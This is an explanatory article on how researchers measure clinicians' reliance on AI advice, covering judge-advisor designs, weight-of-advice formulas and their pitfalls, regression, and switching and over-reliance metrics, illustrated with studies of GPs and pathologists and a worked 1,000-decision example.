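# Measuring how clinicians use AI advice: calibration diagrams, judge-advisor statistics and override distributions

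## What a study must record before reliance can be measured

AI systems now advise clinicians on many kinds of decision. They may mark a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray, propose a diagnosis for a photographed mole, or estimate a patient's risk of complications after surgery. The clinician remains responsible for the decision, and reliance is the extent to which that decision follows the AI's advice. Researchers measure reliance because advice helps patients only if clinicians take it when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong. Even an accurate system does not guarantee that they will do this. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies with health professionals, cites a randomised trial in which access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning,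 although the chatbot alone did better on the task than the physicians.

Researchers report reliance in three ways: statistics on how far a judgement moves towards advice, rates and distributions of overrides (final decisions that differ from the AI's advice), and diagrams that compare stated confidence with what turned out to be true. All three draw on the same few records, and researchers usually cannot reconstruct a record they did not collect at the time.

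### Trust and reliance

Many studies ask people how far they trust the system. Of the 140 studies that *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers, 57 explicitly measured trust, and 41 of those did so mainly by self-report. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave the standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. A questionnaire can capture that attitude, but reliance is a behaviour, so researchers have to observe it in people's decisions.

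Trust and reliance can differ for ordinary reasons. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A junior doctor who doubts the software may still accept its reading at four in the morning. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. Trust and agreement are then both high, but the advice may not have changed any decisions.

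Where researchers have measured both trust and reliance, the link is weak. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found them quite low on average. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* validated a newer questionnaire. Among the 146 participants whose first triage decision differed from the AI's recommendation, trust scores correlated with reliance at 0.35, which leaves almost nine-tenths of the variation in reliance unexplained. The correlations for two older questionnaires were 0.24 and 0.07. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, in part because of social barriers to asking an expert. This last finding is qualitative and comes from lay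 participants.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that clinicians' attitudes towards AI guided how readily they accepted its recommendations in 10 of the 11 studies that examined this. None of those studies tested whether the attitudes affected performance, however, and a clinician who accepts more advice will also accept more wrong advice unless she can tell good from bad. It therefore makes sense to record both trust and behaviour for each case. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) did this in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* with 68 health professionals, 59 of them registered nurses. Each participant worked through 21 written cases, and the researchers examined a three-item trust rating together with the choice to accept or reject the AI's recommendation.

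### The four data points

To measure reliance fully, a study must record four things for each case. The initial judgement is what the clinician decides or estimates before seeing the AI's advice. The advice is the AI's recommendation as the clinician saw it. The final decision is what the clinician decides after seeing the advice. The reference standard is the best available determination of the truth, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict, and researchers use it to mark the other three right or wrong.

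Suppose an AI system flags a nodule on a scan and the radiologist reports a nodule. Unless the study recorded the radiologist's judgement before the advice was shown, nobody can tell whether the radiologist followed the software or would have reported the nodule anyway. With that initial judgement, a researcher can count how often radiologists change their minds, but also needs a reference standard to tell whether the changes were correct.

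The reference standard needs particular care, because an error in it can make a sound decision look like a mistake. Some advice can't be marked simply right or wrong, because a chatbot's answer can be partly correct, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe of large language models in general. The source of the advice also matters. In 12 of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, the researchers simulated the AI and wrote or controlled its advice. This let them set how often the advice was wrong, but the pattern of errors in a real system may be quite different.

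Studies of clinicians often record only part of what is needed. In the same review, 33 studies measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice, such as agreeing with it or switching to it. Only five measured all three. Jackson and colleagues recommend that future studies measure all three and report performance for the clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together. Without data on what clinicians did with the advice, a researcher who finds no improvement cannot tell whether the clinicians ignored good advice or followed bad advice.

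### The judge-advisor design

Studies usually collect these data with a judge-advisor design, a method from psychology in which a person makes a judgement, receives advice, and may then revise the judgement. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the "judge-advisor system" in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they thought it necessary because research on group decisions mostly dealt with equal partners, and research on individual decisions left out the exchange with other people. Neither described someone who takes legal or medical advice but remains responsible for the outcome. A clinician using an AI system is in much the same position.

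The 1995 experiment already varied when the advice appeared. As Joaquin (2023) describes it in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, participants answered two-option questions about business news, such as whether Americans spent 41% of their food money in supermarkets or in restaurants, and gave a probability, from 0.5 to 1, that their answer was correct. "Independent" judges answered, saw the advice and answered again. "Cued" judges saw the advice before they answered. "Dependent" judges saw the advice but not the question, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. The independent judges finished with the highest accuracy. But the experimenters randomly assigned participants to judge or advise, so the advisors knew no more than the judges, and the result may not hold for an AI system that is more accurate than its user.

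The procedure has changed little in thirty years. For *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran experiments with 348 lay crowd workers on three non-medical tasks. In one task, participants predicted whether a person with a given profile earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read the AI's prediction with a short explanation, made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. The profiles came from a dataset with known answers, and the researchers selected AI models that were right in 35 of 50 test cases.

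A calibration diagram of people's own judgements requires the confidence ratings, or something like them, in addition to the four data points. Sniezek and Buckley collected confidence as probabilities. A researcher can compare a stated probability of 0.7 directly with how often the person turns out to be right, but can't do the same with a "5" on a seven-point scale, because it doesn't correspond to a specific probability.

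The same design works with practising clinicians. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of these (10%). In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and dermatologists kept their answer in 487 (86%). The researchers could not have calculated either percentage if they had recorded only final decisions.

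### When the clinician sees the advice

In a sequential design, the clinician makes a judgement, sees the advice and then revises. In a concurrent design, the advice is on the screen from the start and the clinician makes one decision. This may be closer to how clinicians use the software at work, but it leaves no initial judgement to record. Raees and Papangelis found a sequential procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments and a concurrent one in four, since some experiments included both. They point out that a concurrent design supports fewer measures, because researchers cannot observe a switch without an initial judgement. Most of this evidence comes from people outside the professions concerned, since 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers.

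A third option is for clinicians to judge the same cases with and without the AI in separate sessions, often several weeks apart so that they forget the details. This gives an unaided judgement for every case, but it is not quite the initial judgement of a sequential study, because clinicians do not always judge the same case the same way twice. If a radiologist calls a scan clear in March and abnormal in April with the AI's help, the advice may have changed her mind, or she may have read the scan differently the second time. Separate sessions therefore suit a comparison of overall accuracy better than a count of individual changes of mind. The choice of design can also affect the clinicians' decisions.

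### A worked example: 1,000 decisions

In an invented data set, ten clinicians each judge 100 cases as diseased or not diseased, see the AI's answer, and decide again. For each of the 1,000 decisions, three digits record whether the initial judgement, the AI advice and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 011 means the clinician was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the clinician ended up right. Raees and Papangelis use the same coding.

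| Code | Initial judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | 620 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 5 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 90 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 35 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 70 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 105 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 5 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 70 |

The rows in which the initial judgement is right add up to 620 + 5 + 90 + 35 = 750, so the clinicians alone are 75% accurate. The rows in which the advice is right add up to 620 + 5 + 70 + 105 = 800, so the AI alone is 80% accurate. The rows in which the final decision is right add up to 620 + 90 + 70 + 5 = 785, so the clinicians with the AI are 78.5% accurate.

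So the clinicians improved by 3.5 percentage points but still did slightly worse than the AI would have done alone. The improvement is a net gain of 35 decisions, because clinicians corrected 75 wrong judgements (codes 011 and 001) and changed 40 right ones to wrong ones (codes 100 and 110).

An initial disagreement is a case in which the initial judgement and the advice differ. When only two answers are possible, one of them is right and the other wrong, so the initial disagreements are the cases whose codes have different first two digits. There are 90 + 35 + 70 + 105 = 300 of them. In the other 700 cases, the clinician and the AI started from the same answer, which was right 625 times and wrong 75 times. Clinicians still changed their answer in ten of those 700 cases. A slip or a second look at the case could explain these changes.

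The accuracy percentages alone do not determine the figure of 300 initial disagreements. If the clinicians are right 750 times and the AI 800 times, both could be right in as few as 550 cases or as many as 750. The number of initial disagreements, and so the number of times the clinicians had a real choice to make, could then be anywhere from 450 down to 50.

When a task has more than two possible answers, as in 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, scores of 1 for right and 0 for wrong don't always show whether the person and the AI agreed. If a dermatologist diagnoses a harmless lesion as melanoma and the AI diagnoses it as a different cancer, both score 0 even though they disagree. Researchers who use such tasks have to record the answers as well as the scores.

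If the same clinicians had reached the same final decisions in a concurrent study, their initial answers would not have been recorded. The first digit would be missing, and the eight rows would collapse into four. The AI and the clinician are both right in 690 decisions and both wrong in 105. Only the AI is right in 110, and only the clinician is right in 95. The full table shows that the clinician gave up a right answer in 35 of the 105 shared errors and was already wrong before seeing the advice in the other 70. The four-row table doesn't separate these two groups, so all 105 could be mistaken for decisions in which the AI misled the clinician.

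Judge-advisor statistics measure how far the advice moved the clinician. For yes-or-no decisions, they count how often clinicians who initially disagreed with the advice switched to it. For numerical estimates, the main statistic is the weight of advice, which is the clinician's shift towards the advice divided by the distance between the initial judgement and the advice. Override rates and distributions show how often clinicians depart from the AI's advice, which clinicians do so and in which cases. They require only the advice and the final decision, so a hospital can compute them from routine logs. Calibration diagrams show whether stated confidence, the clinician's or the AI's, matches how often the judgement proves right, so they require stated probabilities and a reference standard.

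## Weight of advice for numerical judgements

Clinicians often express a judgement as a number, such as a patient's risk of cancer or the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. When an AI system gives its own number, the clinician can ignore it, adopt it or choose a value in between. The weight of advice expresses that choice as a single number.

The measure comes from *Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997). *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) describes that study's task. Participants used the size and colour of an area on a map to estimate how many cattle in Britain had an infection, then saw an estimate that supposedly came from another person doing the same task.

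The formula treats the final judgement as a blend of two numbers. If *w* is the share that goes to the advice, then

final = (1 − *w*) × initial + *w* × advice

Subtracting the initial judgement from both sides leaves final − initial = *w* × (advice − initial), and so

*w* = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a general practitioner (GP) puts a patient's risk of cancer at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and revises the estimate to 50%. The GP has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. Staying at 30% would give 0 and moving to 70% would give 1. The weight can also fall outside this range. A final estimate of 90% gives 1.5 because the GP has gone past the advice, and one of 10% gives −0.5 because the GP has moved away from it. With yes-or-no answers, a GP who disagrees with the AI can only keep the first answer or switch, so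 each initial disagreement scores 0 or 1 and the average is the switch fraction.

### Where the ratio breaks down

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the initial judgement, because the formula divides by the difference between them. Researchers usually drop these cases, as Pálfi and colleagues did with 215 of their 3,140 responses (7%). However, advice that agrees with a clinician's judgement can still increase their confidence, which the weight of advice does not measure. The GPs in that study also gave a range that they were almost certain contained their estimate, and they narrowed it more when the algorithm's figure was close to their own.

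Cases of near agreement cause more trouble because the formula divides by a very small number. If the initial estimate is 68, the advice 70 and the final estimate 60, the weight is −8/2 = −4. If the initial estimate is 30 and the advice is still 70, the same eight-point drop gives −8/40 = −0.2. One case of near agreement can distort an average. Nine responses with a weight of 0.5 and one with a weight of −4 have a mean of 0.05, which suggests that the clinicians almost ignored the advice.

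One remedy is a minimum-gap rule, under which the researcher leaves out every case where the advice and the initial judgement differ by less than, say, five points. The researcher should fix the cut-off before looking at the data, since different cut-offs can produce different averages. Under this rule, the result applies only to cases of clear disagreement.

A more common remedy is to clip the weights by raising negative values to 0 and lowering values above 1 to 1. Pálfi and colleagues clipped 106 responses. In the example above, clipping changes the −4 to 0 and raises the mean from 0.05 to 0.45, which is closer to most of the responses. But clipping also hides real behaviour, because a clinician who moves their estimate away from the advice gets the same score as one who ignores it.

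Clipping negative weights to zero can create an effect where none exists. A clinician who ignores the AI may still give a slightly different estimate each time. If her initial estimate is 30 and the advice is 70, final estimates of 20 on one occasion and 40 on another give weights of −0.25 and 0.25, which correctly average to zero. After clipping, the weights are 0 and 0.25, and the average is 0.125. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) set their limits at −5 and 5 instead, to capture people who ended up more confident than the advice.

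Some researchers replace the formula with a version that always lies between 0 and 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, use this one, in which the vertical bars mean the size of a difference regardless of its sign:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The two formulas agree when the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice. Outside that range, the normalised version loses the direction of the change. For an initial estimate of 30, advice of 70 and a final estimate of 10, it gives 20/(60 + 20) = 0.25, whereas the original gives −0.5. A clinician who moved ten points towards the advice, from 30 to 40, would also score 0.25. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

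| Initial | Advice | Final | Weight of advice | Clipped to 0–1 | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 70 | 90 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 68 | 70 | 60 | −4 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 70 | 70 | 60 | undefined | undefined | 0.5 |

The last row of the table also shows that when the advice equals the initial estimate, the normalised version gives exactly 0.5 for any change, in either direction. A reader would take 0.5 to mean that the clinician moved halfway to the advice, when in fact the clinician started at the advised value and moved away from it.

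### What an average weight can hide

Suppose the ten clinicians in the invented data set also estimate one patient's risk as a percentage. All of them start at 30%, and the AI's estimate is 70%. The mean weight of advice is 0.5 if all ten finish at 50%, and it is also 0.5 if five stay at 30% and five adopt 70%. But if the hospital refers every patient with a risk above 60% to a specialist, none of the clinicians would refer the patient in the first case and five would in the second.

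Pálfi and colleagues found something close to the second pattern when they tested 157 GPs. Each GP read 20 descriptions of invented patients with symptoms that could suggest bowel cancer and estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have it. The GP then saw the estimate from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and answered again. The screen showed the GP's first answers, but the researchers made GPs retype any they wanted to keep, so that nobody would leave an answer unchanged out of laziness.

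The mean weight was 0.54, but the GPs rarely split the difference, as only 12% of the weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6. They ignored the algorithm completely in 29.0% of responses and adopted its figure exactly in 27.2%. A histogram makes this pattern easy to see, and a study that reports a mean weight should at least add the shares of responses at 0 and at 1.

The choice of average also affects the result. On average, the GPs' initial estimates were 16.5 percentage points from the algorithm's, and the GPs moved 10.2 points towards it. The ratio of these averages is 0.62, higher than the mean weight of 0.54. The mean weight counts every response equally, whereas the ratio gives more influence to responses that began far from the advice.

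Soll and Larrick (2009) had already described the two strategies behind such a histogram. People revising an estimate after seeing someone else's tend either to choose one of the two numbers or to average them. They found that people favour choosing, although most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 judge-advisor studies and found that compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption fairly rare. But the mix varies widely, and in some of the studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. The GPs were unusually willing to adopt the algorithm's figure outright, and did so in more than a quarter of their responses.

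### Separating whether people move from how far

Helmer and colleagues used a two-stage model that first estimates how often people decline advice, adopt it or compromise, and then how far they move toward it when they compromise. In this model, a factor such as experience can affect one stage without affecting the other.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used a similar division in experiments with more than 1,100 lay crowd workers. Participants moved a slider between two labelled ends to judge, for example, which city a photograph showed or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They then saw advice and could move the slider again. The researchers called a response "activated" if this second movement was at least the width of the slider's knob, 3.5% of the scale, to avoid counting small accidental movements as changes of judgement. Depending on the task, 34% to 54.5% of responses were activated.

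All participants on a task received advice from the same source, but the researchers told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from people. The label affected how often participants moved. On three of the four tasks, they moved more often when the advice was labelled "AI". On the sarcasm task, which most of them thought people would do better, they moved more often when it was labelled "human". Among those who moved, the researchers found no significant difference in the weights. Comparing each group's mean weight would have shown a difference, but not that it came from how often participants moved. The researchers report similar results from dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion.

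Outside experiments, people may have to open the AI tool before they can see its advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, included this step in a forecasting game with 69 online participants. Some never asked for the AI's advice, and others tried to get it and failed. A researcher who gave all of them a weight of advice of 0 would mistake missing advice for rejected advice.

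### Regression instead of a ratio

A researcher can avoid dividing by small numbers altogether by fitting one equation to all the cases:

final = *a* + *b*₁ × initial + *b*₂ × advice

Here *b*₂ corresponds to the weight of advice and *b*₁ to the weight on the clinician's own estimate. The two need not add up to 1. The constant *a* captures any general tendency to give higher or lower numbers the second time. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) developed a mixed-effects form of this regression for advice taking, which accounts for each person contributing many judgements.

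A simplified version shows why cases of near agreement no longer distort the estimate much. If a researcher fits only the equation final − initial = *w* × (advice − initial), least squares weights each case by the square of its gap. If the nine ordinary cases in the earlier example each have a gap of 40 points and the tenth has a gap of 2, the ordinary cases each carry a weight of 1,600 and the tenth carries a weight of 4. The estimate is then 0.499, compared with a mean of 0.05 for the raw ratios.

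Regression works poorly when the initial estimates and the advice rise and fall together, a problem called collinearity. This is likely in medicine because the clinician and the AI usually examine the same patient or image. In an extreme case, the AI's figure is always exactly five points above the clinician's initial estimate, and her final estimate is always 2.5 points above her initial one. She may be moving halfway towards the AI's figure, or she may be ignoring it and adding 2.5 points out of caution. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so regression cannot distinguish between them. In less extreme cases it can, but with a wide margin of error.

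A regression coefficient is still an average, so if half the clinicians ignore the advice and half adopt it, the coefficient may again be about 0.5 unless the researcher lets it vary from person to person. Regression therefore complements the histogram rather than replacing it.

### How far people usually move, and how far they should

Most research on advice has found that people move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, meaning that people give their own estimate more weight than the adviser's. Pálfi and colleagues list three possible reasons: people may stay too close to the first number they thought of, they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, and they may be overconfident. However, people do not usually ignore advice altogether. Harvey and Fischer found that even experienced participants took some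 advice from novices, and interpreted this as a reluctance to reject help completely. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share the responsibility.

The usual rule of thumb, which goes back to Soll and Larrick, is that people move about 30% of the way toward the advice. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) found a somewhat higher mean weight of 0.39 across 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. They also found signs that studies with low weights were less likely to be published, so the true average may be lower. The description of the adviser made the clearest difference, with a mean weight of 0.32 when it suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

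The weights given to advice from algorithms are just as mixed. According to Pálfi and colleagues, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found weights of 0.35 to 0.45, and evidence that people gave algorithms' advice more weight than other people's. But national security professionals in one of its experiments gave the advice much less weight, between 0.15 and 0.30, even on questions outside their own field.

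Clinicians may also prefer algorithms to colleagues. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, asked 283 palliative care professionals to estimate whether patients would survive for two weeks. Everyone received the same advice, which came from a prognostic algorithm, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from another clinician. The mean weight was 0.44 for advice labelled as the algorithm's and 0.31 for advice labelled as a colleague's. This happened although the researchers had told the algorithm group that the tool was only as accurate as a doctor or a nurse. (Anyone reusing the formula printed in that paper should check the sign. It ignores the sign of the denominator but keeps the sign of the numerator, so a clinician who moves from 70 towards advice of 30 would get a negative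 weight.)

Whether any of these weights is too low depends on how accurate the adviser is. The argument for 50% is that errors partly cancel when two people average their estimates. Yaniv (2012) explains that an average has less random error than the individual estimates, and that it will be close to the truth if the estimates share little bias. Equal weights work best when the two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Two students guessing the distance between two cities meet these conditions, but a clinician and an AI system may not.

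If the errors are independent and neither side tends to be too high or too low, the best weight on the advice is

*w* = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁ is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the clinician's errors and σ₂ that of the AI's. Equal errors give 0.5. If the clinician's errors are typically 10 points and the AI's 5 points, the best weight is 100/125 = 0.8, and the blend has a typical error of about 4.5 points. A clinician who split the difference would have a typical error of 5.6 points and would do worse than the AI alone. At the customary 30%, the typical error would be 7.2 points.

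The best weight depends as much on whether the two estimates are independent as on how accurate they are. If the clinician and the AI tend to misjudge the same cases, the clinician's estimate adds less information. In the example just given, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the best weight from 0.8 to 1, so the clinician would do best to adopt the AI's figure every time.

Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight in their experiment was also close to 1. If so, the GPs discounted the advice, even though their average weight of 0.54 is one of the highest in the literature. A weight near 1 would be best partly because the researchers included only facts that QCancer takes into account, so the GPs had no private knowledge to contribute. In a real consultation, a GP may know the patient and can see how ill they look, so a lower weight could be sensible.

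### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind in pathology. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of pathology staff, and just over half had more than 15 years' experience. For each of 20 images of stained tissue, they estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can miss a mutation when the sample contains too few tumour cells.

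The participants first judged all 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with the AI's estimate and a display of the cells it had detected. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working system, not a simulation. Its estimates were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially too high or too low on the rest.

On average, participants estimated more accurately with the AI than alone. Their typical error against the reference standard fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

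To measure reliance, the researchers fitted the regression described above to all 560 AI-assisted estimates. The coefficient was 0.55 for the participant's own earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, so the two had almost equal weight. Under time pressure, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the coefficient for the participant's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The mean of the normalised measure also rose, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

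The researchers then checked whether the changes mattered in practice. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 cases, participants switched to the AI's side of 25%. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in the other 38, where participants had been correct before they switched. These switches therefore made more judgements wrong than right, even though the AI's advice reduced the average error.

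Weight of advice does not measure whether a change in an estimate affects a clinical decision. Suppose the true figure is 20%, the pathologist first says 22%, the AI says 30% and the pathologist settles on 26%. The weight is a moderate 0.5, but the change makes the sample appear suitable for a test that it may fail. A move from 40% to 80% would be ten times as large and would not affect that decision.

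Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38/560). Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. The 560 cases include many in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong to begin with, so the rate does not measure how often wrong advice misled participants who were right at first. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 cases each. In these cases, the final estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points), but 19 cases per condition are too few to be conclusive.

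The two-week gap makes all of these figures harder to interpret, because an answer may have changed only because the same image was read a second time. Some of the 38 overturned judgements may have been borderline estimates that would have crossed the 25% line without the advice.

The regression is vulnerable to the same problem. Suppose the true percentages vary across images with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the pathologist's first and second estimates and the AI's estimates all have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if the pathologist never saw the AI's estimates, regressing the second estimates on the first estimates and the AI's would give each a coefficient of about 0.47, because both track the true percentages. Real pathologists repeat some of their own errors, which would lower the AI's coefficient. But only a comparison group that judged the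 images twice without AI could show how much of the 0.44 reflects the AI's influence, and the experiment had none.

The pathologists' 0.44 and the GPs' 0.54 are therefore less comparable than they appear. The GPs' figure is a mean of clipped ratios with a known distribution, and the GPs changed their answers straight after seeing the advice. The pathologists' figure comes from a model that fits a single weight of advice for all participants, so it could reflect 28 people who compromised or a group divided between those who ignored the AI and those who followed it.

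### Anchoring or sensible averaging

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the AI's positive coefficient as evidence of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number even when it is irrelevant. But someone who combined two useful estimates optimally would also produce a positive coefficient. The size of the influence does not show whether it was justified. Schreiner (2024) notes in *Time for an update* that researchers can measure the influence of an unrelated number, an algorithm's output or scientific evidence in the same way.

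Researchers also use anchoring to explain opposite results. Those who study egocentric discounting argue that people anchor on their own first estimate and give advice too little weight, whereas Rosbach and colleagues argue that people anchor on the AI's estimate and may give it too much. If anchoring can explain either result, a weight of 0.44 is poor evidence for it.

It is better to compare the weight with the accuracy of the advice. The AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's in 297 cases and further from it in 234. With two sources so evenly matched, sensible averaging would give the advice a weight of roughly 0.5, and the participants' estimates improved.

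Rosbach and colleagues also ran the regression separately for these two groups of cases. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its estimate was the better one and 0.30 when it was the worse one. This suggests that the pathologists could often tell good advice from bad, which would be evidence against blind anchoring. The researchers emphasise instead that bad advice still had some influence. Both interpretations are uncertain because the grouping could create part of the difference. When the AI is closer to the truth, its estimate will also tend to be closer to any reasonable second estimate, whether or not the pathologist used the advice.

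An experimenter can get around this by changing the advice at random. Vodrahalli and colleagues shifted the advice by a fifth of the scale in a random direction in half the cases. If final estimates move by four points for every ten points of random shift, the advice must have caused the movement, since the shift carries no information about the case.

That would establish how strongly the advice influences people, but not why. The trial by Bruun and colleagues is more informative about the reason. The same number had a weight of 0.44 when clinicians thought it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they thought it came from a colleague. If they had simply been drawn towards whatever number was on the screen, the weight should have been the same under either label, so at least part of the number's influence depended on what they believed about its source.

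## Right and wrong patterns in yes-or-no decisions

Many clinical decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. With a reference standard, a researcher can mark every switch to the AI's answer as a correction or a mistake. The eight patterns in the 1,000-decision example separate the two, but the weight of advice does not. Researchers combine the eight counts in different ways, and two of the most common methods lead to opposite conclusions about the same clinicians.

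### Agreement and switching

The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. In the example, the two match when the last two digits of the code are the same, as in 111, 011, 100 and 000. These rows add up to 620 + 70 + 35 + 70 = 795, so the agreement fraction is 79.5%.

This total overstates how much the clinicians relied on the AI, because they already agreed with it in 700 cases before they saw any advice. They then switched to the AI's answer in 105 cases and away from it in 10, which raised the total by 95. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Under what influence*. In their knee MRI experiment, radiologists' final decisions matched the AI's advice 71% of the time, but the radiologists switched to its answer in only 3% of cases.

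The switch fraction removes this problem by counting only initial disagreements. The example has 300 of them, and clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 35 + 70 = 105, so the switch fraction is 35%. It still doesn't show whether switching helped. With the same switch fraction of 35%, the clinicians' final accuracy would have been 85.5% if all 105 switches had been to right answers and 64.5% if all had been to wrong answers.

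### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To separate good switches from bad ones, a researcher divides the 300 disagreements according to who was right. The AI was right in 175 of them (codes 011 and 010) and the clinician in 125 (codes 101 and 100). Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed one measure for each group:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = N₀₁₁ / (N₀₁₁ + N₀₁₀) = 70/175 = 40%

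relative self-reliance (RSR) = N₁₀₁ / (N₁₀₁ + N₁₀₀) = 90/125 = 72%

Here N₀₁₁ is the number of decisions with code 011, and so on. The clinicians accepted 40% of the corrections the AI offered. When the AI wrongly contradicted a right answer, they kept that answer 72% of the time. Ideally, both measures would be 100%.

In the example, raising RAIR by one percentage point adds 1.75 correct decisions, while raising RSR by one point adds 1.25, because the AI was right in more of the disagreements than the clinicians were. If RSR stayed at 72%, the clinicians would need a RAIR of about 49% to match the AI's accuracy of 80%.

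Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone (described in Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*). The clinicians in the example finish at 78.5%, so they fail this test, although a researcher can still calculate their RAIR and RSR.

### Three definitions of over-reliance

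RAIR and RSR belong to what Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view, which ten of the 22 experiments in their review used. Another ten used the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. The remaining two used the dominance view, which comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) and gives each of the eight patterns its own name.

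| Code | Decisions | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 620 | appropriate reliance | not classified | beneficial reliance |
| 110 | 5 | under-reliance | not classified | detrimental under-reliance |
| 101 | 90 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| 100 | 35 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
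| 011 | 70 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| 010 | 105 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| 001 | 5 | appropriate reliance | not classified | beneficial under-reliance |
| 000 | 70 | over-reliance | not classified | detrimental reliance |

Under the traditional definition, over-reliance means finishing with the AI's answer when it is wrong. The AI was wrong in 200 cases, and the clinicians finished with its answer in 35 + 70 = 105 of them, so the over-reliance rate is 52.5%. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI's advice when it is right. The AI was right in 800 cases, and the clinicians finished with a different answer in 5 + 105 = 110 of them, so the under-reliance rate is 13.75%.

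The appropriateness view counts only cases in which the clinician and the AI initially disagreed. Clinicians switched to the AI's wrong answer in 35 of the 125 cases where they had been right (28%), and they kept their own wrong answer in 105 of the 175 cases where the AI was right (60%).

According to the appropriateness figures, the bigger problem is that clinicians ignore good advice. A hospital that saw only the traditional figures would probably decide that its clinicians follow the AI too readily, and might add warnings to the software, which could lead them to ignore even more good advice.

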